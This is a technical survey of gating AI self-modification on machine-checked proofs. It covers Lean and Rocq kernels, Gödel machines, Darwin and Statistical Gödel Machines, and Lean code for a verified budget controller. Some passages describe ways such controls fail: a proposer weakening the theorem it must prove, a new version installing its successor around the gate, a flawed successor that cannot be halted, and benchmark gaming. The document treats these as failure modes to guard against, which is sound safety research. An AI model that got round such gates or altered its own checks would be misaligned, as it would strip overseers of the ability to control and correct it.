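# Formal Verification of Successive Self-Modifications in AI Systems Using Proof Assistants

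## Self-modifying systems and machine-checked proof

A self-modifying system is a computer program that can change its own code. Formal verification means proving mathematically, rather than testing, that a program meets a precisely stated requirement. One proposal is to let an AI system rewrite itself any number of times, provided that each rewrite comes with a machine-checked proof that some chosen property still holds. No general AI system works under such a rule today, but researchers have separately built agents that rewrite themselves and proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean and Rocq (until recently called Coq) that can check every step of a proof.

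### Changing in place and building a successor

A self-modifying system may swap one routine for a faster one, adjust the numerical parameters of a neural network, or replace itself entirely. The formal model in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) treats all of these alike. At each time step the agent picks a pair (a, p), where a is an ordinary action and p is the policy (the complete rule for choosing actions) that it will follow at the next step. If the agent leaves itself unchanged, p is the policy it is already running. In this model, even a one-line edit counts as choosing a whole new program, though one that closely resembles the old one.

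*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a change as self-modification only if the system itself computes it. This excludes blind damage to the code and edits by an external agent, so retraining by engineers does not make a model self-modifying. The distinction matters less for verification than one might expect, because the proof that a new version is safe is the same whoever wrote that version.

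A system can edit itself in place, or it can build a successor and hand over to it. Bas Steunebrink, a computer scientist then building self-reflective software at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, compared the two in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Reasoning about oneself in place is hard because automated reasoning ordinarily assumes that its subject stays fixed, and the subject here includes the reasoner's own running state. Editing in place is also dangerous because a program that makes a mistake may disable itself irreversibly. A successor can be stored in a file as fixed text while the old version examines it, which removes the first problem and reduces the second. But Steunebrink warned that it may be technically impossible to halt a successor that turns out to be both flawed and powerful.

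A successor may also share nothing with its maker. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, distinguishes trusting one's future self from building another agent. Building another agent more directly raises the problem of giving it the right goals, which the survey calls value loading.

In proofs, it is convenient to treat every self-modification, including an in-place edit, as producing a successor system. The original system is v0, the result of its first change is v1, and so on.

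### What a proof assistant does

The user of a proof assistant writes definitions, which may describe mathematical objects or ordinary programs, and then states theorems about them. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives a good example. An AI agent translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved a theorem about the translation. The definitions include two functions, compress and decompress. The theorem is that, for every block of data d smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (a gigabyte) and every compression level k,

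decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

A test suite tries some of these inputs. The theorem covers all of them.

People rarely write the proof out in full. Instead, they write a proof script, a series of commands called tactics. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* describes a tactic as working on a list of goals, each consisting of a claim to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. The tactic either fails or replaces a goal with zero or more subgoals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. For example, to prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", one tactic moves "A and B" into the assumptions and leaves "B and A" as the goal. Another splits this goal into two, B and A. A third closes each of them with the matching half of the assumption.

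Meanwhile, the tactics have built a proof term, the complete formal proof that the script only sketches. In this example, it is a function that takes a pair (a proof of A, a proof of B) and returns the pair in reverse order. Lean and Rocq treat every statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and every proof as an item of that type. The Rocq Prover manual therefore describes the kernel, the core program on which everything else rests, as a type checker, which verifies that the proof term has the type corresponding to the theorem.

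Kernels are small because they handle only a simple core language, and other parts of the software first translate the user's notation into it. De Moura asks for a few thousand lines of code, few enough for a person to audit completely. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) puts the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, at about 400 lines.

### Why the finder of a proof needs no trust

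Finding a proof and checking one are different tasks. Barendregt and Wiedijk write in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that provability is undecidable, but that it is decidable whether something is a proof of a given statement. No program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. However, a program can check a candidate proof of a given statement by comparing each step with a short list of rules.

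A proof can take much longer to find than to check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had worked on it with the company's AI, Claude, for about six weeks, according to UA.News' *Two organizations say they verified proof of Riemann hypothesis using Claude AI*. The proof was some 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The Lean community certified it a day later, after running several independent checkers, and nobody had to follow the proof's ideas to check it. The comparison is rough, because elapsed time is a poor measure of the computation used.

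Checking a proof can be slow. Some proofs contain steps that amount to "run this calculation and the answer is b", and a checker that accepts such steps has to do the calculation. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that accepting them makes it somewhat harder to keep the checker simple, but they think this is justified.

That demand goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system dates from 1968. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. A sceptic who distrusts a proof's origin can then write a checker and run it. Bugs in tactics become nearly harmless because, according to the Lean manual, the worst they can cause is a confusing error message. The same applies to an AI model that searches for proofs. Even if the model is unreliable or hostile, a correct kernel will reject any invalid proof.

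Some proof assistants are equally strict but do not store their proofs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes this rival design, which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s, when memory was too small to hold whole proofs. An LCF-style program performs each proof step and then discards it, and the programming language guarantees that only the rules of inference can produce an object of type "theorem". A sceptic must trust the kernel that implements those rules, since it produces no certificate for a second program to check. Stored proofs are attractive for a system that changes itself many times because an auditor could recheck the whole history years later, with a checker that did not exist when the changes were made.

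### The proof gate

Checking a proof takes little computation, and security engineers have already used it to accept code from untrusted sources. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) describes a program that receives machine code with a proof that the code is safe, checks the proof, and then runs the code. A proof gate applies the same check to a system's own next version.

1. A proposer, which may be the current version vₙ or an AI model working for it, writes a candidate vₙ₊₁.
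2. The gate inserts the text of the candidate into a fixed theorem statement, for instance "if vₙ satisfies the invariant, then so does vₙ₊₁". The invariant is the property that every change must preserve.
3. The proposer looks for a proof by any method it likes and submits what it finds.
4. The gate confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, from permitted axioms only, and runs the kernel on it.
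5. If the kernel accepts, the gate installs the candidate. Otherwise vₙ keeps running.

The gate, not the proposer, must set the statement to be proved, because a proposer that could alter the statement could prove something easier. This happens even without malicious intent. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project in which AI agents translate mathematical literature into Lean, the designers thought that prompting agents to leave existing statements alone was too weak a safeguard. Their software records a hash, a short fingerprint, of every existing statement before an agent starts work, and rejects the output if any hash has changed.

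Lean has had a general tool for the job, comparator, since June 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it whenever a proof may be malicious, which includes unreviewed AI output. A trusted party writes a challenge file containing theorem statements without proofs, and the untrusted party submits a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated sandbox. It then confirms that the statements match, including every definition they depend on, that the proofs use no forbidden axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept them. According to the joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), the Lean community used comparator on Alpöge's 17 million lines to establish that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator does most of what step 4 requires, but it does not write the statement or install anything.

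Existing self-modifying agents test their changes by experiment instead of proving them beneficial. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built an agent that proves theorems in Lean and rewrites its own prompts, tools and working procedure. A fixed runtime that the agent cannot edit rechecks every proof. Over 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out problems that the agent solved rose from 12.7 to 45.1 percent, though not steadily. However, Lean does not verify the agent's changes to itself. A rewritten agent enters evaluation if it runs and passes basic smoke tests, and its benchmark score then affects how likely it is to be used to produce later versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent on which this work builds, also validates its changes by experiment. The Gödel machine, the design it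 is named after, permits a rewrite only after a proof that the rewrite is beneficial.

### The induction behind "successive"

Let I(v) mean that version v satisfies the invariant. If the builders have proved I(v₀), and the gate installs vₙ₊₁ only with a proof that I(vₙ) implies I(vₙ₊₁), then I(v₁) follows from I(v₀), I(v₂) from I(v₁), and by induction every version the system reaches satisfies the invariant. This argument doesn't require anyone to know in advance what those versions will look like.

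A program that controls a heater might have the invariant that it never requests more than 2 kilowatts, whatever the sensors report. The first change replaces its weather forecast, and the second rewrites its control rule to run faster. Each proof shows only that the new version keeps the limit if the previous version did, yet together the proofs make the hundredth version as certain to keep it as the first. With testing alone, the risk accumulates. If each tested change had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the limit unnoticed, the chance that the limit survived 100 changes would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

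However, the heater's invariant still allows v1 to keep its own requests low while installing v2 without going through the gate, after which the induction no longer applies. Either the invariant must also require that a version changes itself only through the gate, or the gate must be placed where no version can write to it. Li and colleagues took the second approach for their runtime. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also considers restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. Code protected in this way never improves.

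### Where the chain can break

As mathematics the induction is beyond dispute. Whether it protects anyone depends on the statement, the checker and the supply of proofs.

A theorem's formal statement may not express what its authors meant. Paulson calls this the most important concern, because proofs about wrong definitions are meaningless, and he thinks it is most serious when a definition has to match something in the real world. For example, the zlib theorem says that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A system that could rewrite both functions, with this theorem as its only invariant, could replace each with a function that returns its input unchanged. The theorem would still hold, and its proof would be trivial, but the data would never get smaller. What would a specification for an AI system have to include to rule out such degenerate versions?

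The proof checker may accept something false. Davis and Myreen list three conditions for trusting it: the logic is sound, the checker's source code is faithful to the logic, and the runtime executes that code correctly. Working provers have had soundness bugs. A harder problem arises when the change replaces the checker itself. The agent then needs assurance that whatever it proves after the change will be true, but *Paradoxes of rational agency* points out that it cannot affirm even the soundness of its present reasoning. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem does not rule out every replacement, however. Davis and Myreen's prover, Milawa, replaces its checker repeatedly as it starts up, and each time the old checker first verifies a proof about the new one.

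**Proof production** may not keep up with self-modification. The gate rejects even a good change if it lacks a proof, so a system that cannot produce proofs stops changing. De Moura presents zlib as an easy case, a sequential algorithm with a clear written specification, simpler than a database engine or a distributed system. An AI system that changed itself every day would need a new proof every day about far larger software, and producing each proof would have to take little enough effort that the system's owners were not tempted to switch off the gate.

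## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof of benefit

The gate in the heater example requires a proof that each new version keeps a limit, but a more ambitious gate would require a proof that the new version is better. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at IDSIA, designed a program with such a gate. The program may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected future reward. Schmidhuber named the design after Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 incompleteness theorems use formal statements that refer to themselves. Nobody has completed a Gödel machine, though several recent systems use the name.

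### The parts of the machine

The machine has one life of T time steps. Its whole memory at step t is a string of bits, s(t). A fixed rule F computes each state from the one before it and from the state of the environment:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

Named segments of this string hold the clock (time), the inputs (x), the outputs (y) and the software (p). The initial software p(1) contains two programs that run side by side. The solver, e(1), interacts with the environment and may be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher tries out small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs.

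A proof technique fills two variables, switchprog and proof. The variable switchprog holds a program that would rewrite p, and proof holds a growing list of theorems. A bit called switchbit starts at 0, and the machine sets it to 1 when it is about to hand control to switchprog. In terms of the proof gate, switchprog is the proposed change, and setting switchbit to 1 authorises its installation.

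The goal is a utility function, typically

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(τ) is the reward received at step τ, and the sum runs from the present step to the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value of that sum, given the current states of the machine and its environment. The probability distribution μ describes how the environment reacts. The designers only need to know a set M of distributions that contains μ. They can also choose another goal, such as maximizing the worst-case reward.

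### Six kinds of axiom, six instructions

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs premises about its hardware, its software and its surroundings. Schmidhuber supplies six kinds.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of computation changes s | Unless a jump is due, the instruction pointer rises by 1 |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of actions | The input 11 in a certain place adds 3 to the total reward |
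| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | Some computable probability distribution generates the inputs |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics, operations on strings | The standard laws of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of s(1), including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at the first step |
| Utility | The goal u | The formula above |

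The axioms describe p(1), and p(1) contains the axioms. Schmidhuber points out that software can include a program that prints all of that software, so p(1) does not have to store a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. The printing program stores one description of its main part and uses it twice, first as a recipe for reproducing the main part and then as data to copy out. The machine can therefore generate any axiom of the form "bits m to n were z at the first step" when a proof requires it.

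A proof technique has six special instructions for building a proof and acting on it:

1. get-axiom(n) appends the nth axiom to the proof.
2. apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth inference rule to theorems m and n and appends the result.
3. delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free memory.
4. set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the technique's scratch space into switchprog.
5. check() tests whether the last theorem justifies running switchprog, and if so runs it.
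6. state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the current state and appends a theorem recording their value and the time.

If a proof technique tries to use an inference rule that does not apply, the machine interrupts the technique. No invalid step can enter the proof, so the proof needs no separate checker. Milner's LCF design uses the same principle.

The last instruction is unusual because it turns an observation into a theorem. Deducing the current contents of memory from the initial state could take a very long time, and sometimes the fastest way to learn a program's output is to run it. But some bits change while the machine reads them, such as those of the instruction pointer, which the reading routine itself updates. The instruction therefore first checks whether the requested bits might change during the read, and does nothing if they might.

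### The target theorem

The check() instruction accepts only a theorem of this form, which Schmidhuber numbers (2):

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)].

The symbol t₁ stands for a particular time step, s(t₁) for the machine's state at that step, and Env(t₁) for the environment's. The operation ⊕ replaces the actual value of switchbit in that state with the value in the brackets and leaves every other bit unchanged. The function u gives the expected reward from then on. The theorem therefore means that the machine can expect more reward by switching at t₁ than by keeping its present software.

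The time t₁ has to lie slightly in the future because checking and switching take time, and a theorem about the present would be out of date before the machine could act on it. Once check() has found a target theorem, it confirms that enough time remains, sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to switchprog.

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed form, numbered (3), which replaces > with ≥, so the machine accepts any change that provably makes things no worse. This is closer to a gate that preserves an invariant, but it also allows an endless series of pointless changes.

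Proving either inequality requires only showing which utility is larger, not calculating both. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install, proving that the rewrite is beneficial may be easy. Schmidhuber also imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should leave now without working out the best route.

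A Gödel machine's rewrites may not look like progress. If its reward comes from pressing a lever forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to press the lever faster. It may even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better by the standard of the current one, which protects the original goal whether or not it was a good one.

### What global optimality rests on

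Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses the worry that a machine that takes the first improvement it finds might miss a much better one. If the axioms are consistent, then for any formalisable utility function, running the switchprog in a proved target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof is only a few lines long. If switchbit stays at 0, the old software keeps running, including its proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality therefore already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would later find. If the searcher were likely to find a much better rewrite soon, waiting would be worth more than switching, and the target theorem would be false.

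The same argument covers what happens after the switch, because utility counts reward until the end of the machine's life. The left-hand side therefore includes the effects of all the changes that the new software will make to itself. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of self-improvement into one. This is a heavy demand, because a Gödel machine has to compare two entire futures before it makes its first change. With an invariant, a proof about v1 needs to establish only what the next link in the chain relies on.

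"Globally optimal" is a misleading name for this result, which shows only that a rewrite is better than continued search by the same searcher, not that it is the best possible program. If the searcher is very poor, continuing the search is worth little, so even a mediocre rewrite will pass.

The assumption of consistency is also too weak, because consistent axioms can still be false. Consistency is necessary, since every statement follows from a contradiction, including a target theorem for a program that erases the machine. But a hardware axiom might give the wrong timing for a memory chip without contradicting any other axiom, and a target theorem derived from it could be false too. Concluding that a proved rewrite is beneficial therefore requires soundness. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with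 a stated probability.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions, no target theorem is provable. He replies that humans cannot do much without a proof either, but this is unconvincing because engineers improve software every day without proving that their changes are beneficial. Löb's theorem adds a further difficulty when the rewrite replaces the proof searcher.

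### The cost hidden in a constant

The initial searcher uses a method called Bias-Optimal Proof Search, which gives each proof technique a share of the running time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance. For a technique w of l(w) instructions, in a language with K possible instructions, that probability might be

P(w) = K^(−l(w)).

The search proceeds in phases i = 1, 2, 3, …. In phase i, it runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for at most 2^i · P(w) steps, undoing each technique's changes to the scratch space after its run. The total time allowed about doubles with each phase.

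Suppose w needs f(k) steps to produce the proof, where k measures the difficulty of the task. It succeeds in the first phase i for which 2^i · P(w) ≥ f(k), so 2^i is less than 2f(k)/P(w). Because the probabilities sum to at most 1, all the phases up to and including that one take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps in total, not counting the undoing. The total is therefore below 4f(k)/P(w), which Schmidhuber writes as O(f(k)/P(w)), where O means "up to a constant factor". Since 1/P(w) does not depend on k, he simplifies this to O(f(k)), the same order of growth as if someone had supplied the right technique at the start.

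The constant is enormous even for a short technique. In a language with 64 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has 1/P(w) = 64²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. If the technique runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes on the order of 10³⁹ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each additional instruction in the technique multiplies the search time by 64.

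Schmidhuber criticises earlier universal search methods, by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter, for constant slowdown factors that are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and that their fixed search procedures can never reduce. A Gödel machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher is worth having and install it, but the initial searcher has to find that first proof at its original speed. Schmidhuber's paper ends by asking which useful theorems the designers should add as axioms so that the searcher does not have to prove them.

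If the first rewrite leaves the searcher intact, the searcher can reuse its earlier work by freezing the successful proof technique, so that later techniques can read, copy and call it but cannot overwrite it. For the next proof, the searcher splits its time equally between techniques that begin with the most recently frozen one and fresh starts. In the example above, if the second proof needs the old 20 instructions followed by 3 new ones, extending the frozen technique multiplies the search time by about 64³, or 262,000, instead of 64²³. If the old technique is useless, the search slows by only a modest constant factor.

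The formula also shows how much a good proposer could shorten the search. If a model trained on existing proofs gave the right technique a probability of one in a million, the factor would fall from 10³⁶ to a million. Schmidhuber wrote long before such models existed, and his initial searcher starts with no mathematics beyond its axioms, so it is a poor guide to how much computation proof search needs now.

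### What Steunebrink built

The first paper on implementing the Gödel machine was *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, a short conference paper by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011). A second, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, followed in 2012. By 2013 Steunebrink had a working platform called Sleight, which he described in his interview with MIRI.

Sleight compiles programs written in Scheme, a small programming language, and runs them on a virtual machine. This is a simulated computer whose internal registers the running program can read and change. The registers include the values of all variables and the call stack, the record of which routines are waiting for which others. Since Sleight also stores code in variables, a running program has complete access to its own source. It can easily cripple itself this way, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the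 virtual machine.

Steunebrink wanted the machine to choose when to inspect itself. Sleight divides computation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gave about 50 million opportunities a second on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. By default, inspecting a process pauses it, so its state stays fixed during the inspection. Sleight can also resume the process at once, so that its state changes while it is being inspected.

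Sleight has a single interpreter, which matters for verification because the hardware axioms then have one finite set of rules to describe. In some earlier self-inspecting languages, an interpreter ran each program, another interpreter ran the first, and so on without end. Steunebrink objected that the rules governing such a machine would have to be circular or have no foundation. Sleight imitates the endless tower of interpreters with a stack of saved interpreter states.

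Steunebrink considered inspecting and modifying running code a solved problem, but work on the proving had barely begun. He was still encoding Sleight's rules of operation in a program that Sleight itself could run, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how automated theorem provers would handle statements about running code that contained the prover and competed with it for time and memory. Steunebrink expected that developers would have to test and correct a growing system, much as parents and schools do with children, and he was not optimistic about starting an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting for results.

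### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting but did not require a proof of benefit. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, no one can prove in practice that a change to an AI system is beneficial. For example, the effect of giving a coding agent an extra testing tool depends on how the underlying language model was trained, so a tool that seems certain to help may confuse the agent in some setups.

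Their system starts with a single coding agent, a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round it selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second model reads the parent's logs from failed tasks and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

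Selection favours agents with high scores and few working children. The weight of an agent with score α and n working children is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

When neither agent has children, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. The stronger agent loses that advantage after about ten working children if the weaker one still has none.

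Testing happens in stages to save money. Every child attempts 10 tasks, those that pass attempt 50 more, and the strongest attempt 200 in total. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems from software repositories. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

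These gains are too large to be noise, and comparison runs help to explain them. The best SWE-bench score was 39 percent when the original agent made all the modifications, and only 23 percent when the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. The best agent also did better than the original when Zhang and colleagues gave both a different language model. The model that proposed improvements had seen the benchmark's hidden tests, so agents could have memorised answers, but a manual inspection found no sign of this.

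The process is much weaker as a safety mechanism. Only 51 percent of the self-modifications produced an agent that retained basic code-editing ability. These failures were tolerable because the system could always return to an earlier agent in its archive, but a system that acts in the world may do damage before anyone restores the old version. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits a property such as safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify the resulting misalignment. The system could not alter its language model, its archive or its rule for selecting parents, so it could change much less of itself than Schmidhuber's design allows.

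A rule requiring a higher score at every step would also have excluded the best SWE-bench agent, because performance dropped twice in its lineage. Schmidhuber's target theorem could in principle permit such a drop, since it accounts for future reward, but this would require proving in advance that the modification would lead to more reward overall.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, took up this problem in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). They found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, and proposed judging it by the scores of all its descendants instead. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises their main theorem as showing that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it from the descendants produced so far.

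*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3 percent for the later Mendel Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The two systems use different language models, so the scores do not show which search method is better. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent, so the judge changes as well as the agent.

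### Acceptance by statistical test

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate that bounds how often benchmark scores will lead the system to install a version that is no better. Let U(s) be the average score of version s on examples drawn from a fixed distribution. The system may use any method to find a candidate, but must then freeze it and compare it with the current version on fresh random draws. It installs the candidate only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that U has not increased.

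Repeated testing would normally let errors accumulate, as in the earlier example of a hundred changes with a 1 percent risk each. Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total error budget, δ, and give the kth test an error level

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These levels never add up to more than δ, however many tests follow. With δ at 5 percent, the level is 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 percent for the second and 0.045 percent for the tenth. If every test is valid, the probability of ever installing a change that fails to improve U is at most 5 percent. Therefore, with at least 95 percent probability, U never falls, provided that its definition stays the same and the system installs exactly what it tested.

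Stricter tests need more data. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is sufficient for one simple kind of test. It gives about 236,000 paired comparisons for a 90 percent chance of accepting a true gain of one percentage point at the first test, and about 500,000 at the hundredth. Better tests need fewer comparisons, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 tasks could not support claims about gains that small.

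In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a method of numerical integration. When it accepted changes after only a quick screening, 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs installed at least one change that was not an improvement. With the certificates, no run did, and the final success rate was slightly higher, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. Ordinary tests at a constant 5 percent level did just as well here and needed fewer evaluations. In simulations where real improvements were small, both methods missed most of them. Of about 18 useful changes proposed per run, the system accepted an average of 1.30 with the constant level and 0.32 with the error budget.

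Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in two rounds. The first candidate scored 11.9 percentage points higher than the existing version in 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the system installed it. The second scored 0.4 points higher during development, but that advantage disappeared in the fresh comparisons, so the system kept the existing version. Each set of comparisons took about half a minute, while the training took about four hours. The experiment included only two decisions, so it doesn't show how such a system would perform over hundreds.

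The statistical guarantee covers only one fixed score on one fixed distribution, so it no longer holds if the world changes or if the system changes what it measures. It also requires a protected layer that no candidate can modify, containing the test, the fresh data and the record of the budget. A Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher after a proof of benefit, but a statistical certificate does not justify rewriting the test that produced it.

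Above all, an average can hide a rare failure. Suppose a new version of the heater's controller exceeds its 2-kilowatt limit on one input in a million. A test on 25,000 random inputs would miss the fault about 97.5 percent of the time, and the new version might well have a better average score. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses of this kind.

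## Writing the axioms and the specification in Lean or Coq

A proof could rule out the heater's one-in-a-million fault, but a proof assistant can only check statements about things that someone has defined in it. Before a proof gate can check any change, its builders must define four things: how the machine works, what the system's program is, what the surroundings may do, and which property every version must have. The Gödel machine's axioms describe much the same things. Users of Lean and Rocq prefer definitions to axioms because a careless definition only describes the wrong thing, while a careless axiom may contradict the others and make every statement provable.

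### The machine, the program and the surroundings

A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what each instruction of a processor, or each construct of a programming language, does. For processors, much of this work already exists. RISC-V International maintains an official model of RISC-V, an open processor design, in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, and software translates that model into Lean and Rocq. The Rocq translation used in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), a project that verified the small teaching operating system xv6, has 59,887 lines. Specifications can also be much shorter. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) reports that essentially the same description of x86 processors takes about 1,600 lines in Sail, 766 in Lean and 1,095 in MM0, a minimal proof language.

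A semantics needs testing as well as proofs. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) supports its Rocq definition with 131 machine-checked lemmas, but catching subtle misreadings of the specification still required the official RISC-V test suites.

The builders next choose between two ways to represent the program. In a shallow embedding, they write the controller directly as a Lean function. In a deep embedding, they represent it as data, such as a syntax tree or a string of bytes, and the semantics defines what happens when that data runs. A proof gate needs a deep embedding because it installs files, so its theorem has to be about the contents of a file. It also needs one to reason about running time. In Lean, two functions that always return the same results are equal, so no theorem about the functions alone can express that one is faster.

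*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) is probably the closest existing model for a self-modifying system. It presents a Lean proof about a small JavaScript engine whose just-in-time compiler writes new machine code at run time, so much of the code the engine executes does not exist when the proof is finished. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and the Lean development has 485,000 lines. The theorem is about the bytes of the finished executable, run instruction by instruction on Sail models of RISC-V and x86 processors, so the proof would have failed if the C compiler had introduced an error that could crash the engine.

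Here the surroundings are a Linux process. Ebner's theorem covers every command line and every file system, and therefore every JavaScript program a user could supply. It holds whatever bits floating-point operations return. Writing down assumptions about the surroundings can expose mistakes. The engine stores pointers in a way that works only if every object's memory address is below 2⁴⁷, and the attempt to prove safety revealed that nothing guaranteed this.

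The property, which takes only a few lines of Lean, is that in every state the process can reach, it either has exited or can take another step. The model has no next step for an illegal instruction or an access to forbidden memory, so a process with this property never crashes. But an engine that calculated 2 + 2 as 5 could satisfy the property, and Ebner does not claim to have proved that the engine computes what the JavaScript standard requires.

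### A budget controller in Lean

All four definitions fit on half a page for a small system, such as the following controller, which receives requests for money and decides how much to pay.

```lean
inductive Prog where
  | const (n : Nat)          -- a fixed amount
  | budget                   -- the money left
  | request                  -- the amount requested
  | half (p : Prog)
  | smaller (p q : Prog)

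def spend : Prog → Nat → Nat → Nat
  | .const n,     _, _ => n
  | .budget,      b, _ => b
  | .request,     _, r => r
  | .half p,      b, r => spend p b r / 2
  | .smaller p q, b, r => min (spend p b r) (spend q b r)

def Safe (p : Prog) : Prop := ∀ b r, spend p b r ≤ b
```

`Prog` is the deep embedding, which represents each version of the controller as a small tree built from these five constructs. `spend` defines the semantics. It takes a version, the money left `b` and the amount `r` requested by the surroundings, and returns the payment. `Safe` means that the payment never exceeds the money left, for any `b` and any `r`.

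This still assumes that someone outside the system correctly subtracts each payment from `b` before the next request. If the budget starts at 100 and the first payment is 30, a safe version can then pay at most 70. The total therefore never exceeds 100, even if a different safe version makes each payment.

The gate and the theorem about chains of versions take a few more lines.

```lean
def Gate (old new : Prog) : Prop := Safe old → Safe new

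inductive Reached (s : Prog) : Prog → Prop where
  | start : Reached s s
  | step {old new : Prog} :
      Reached s old → Gate old new → Reached s new

theorem chain_safe {s v : Prog}
    (hs : Safe s) (h : Reached s v) : Safe v := by
  induction h with
  | start => exact hs
  | step _ ok ih => exact ok ih
```

The proposer must prove `Gate old new` for each change. `Reached s v` means that zero or more accepted changes lead from `s` to `v`. The theorem `chain_safe` shows by induction that every version reached this way is safe, assuming that the starting version is safe (`hs`). This assumption is essential because if the old version were unsafe, "if the old version is safe, so is the new one" would be true of any new version, and the gate would accept anything.

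Here are a starting version, a change that passes and a change that cannot.

```lean
def v0 : Prog := .smaller .request .budget
def v1 : Prog := .smaller .request (.half .budget)

theorem v0_safe : Safe v0 := by
  intro b r
  show min r b ≤ b
  omega

theorem v1_accepted : Gate v0 v1 := by
  intro _ b r
  show min r (b / 2) ≤ b
  omega

theorem request_rejected : ¬ Gate v0 .request := by
  intro h
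  have bad : 1 ≤ 0 := h v0_safe 0 1
  omega
```

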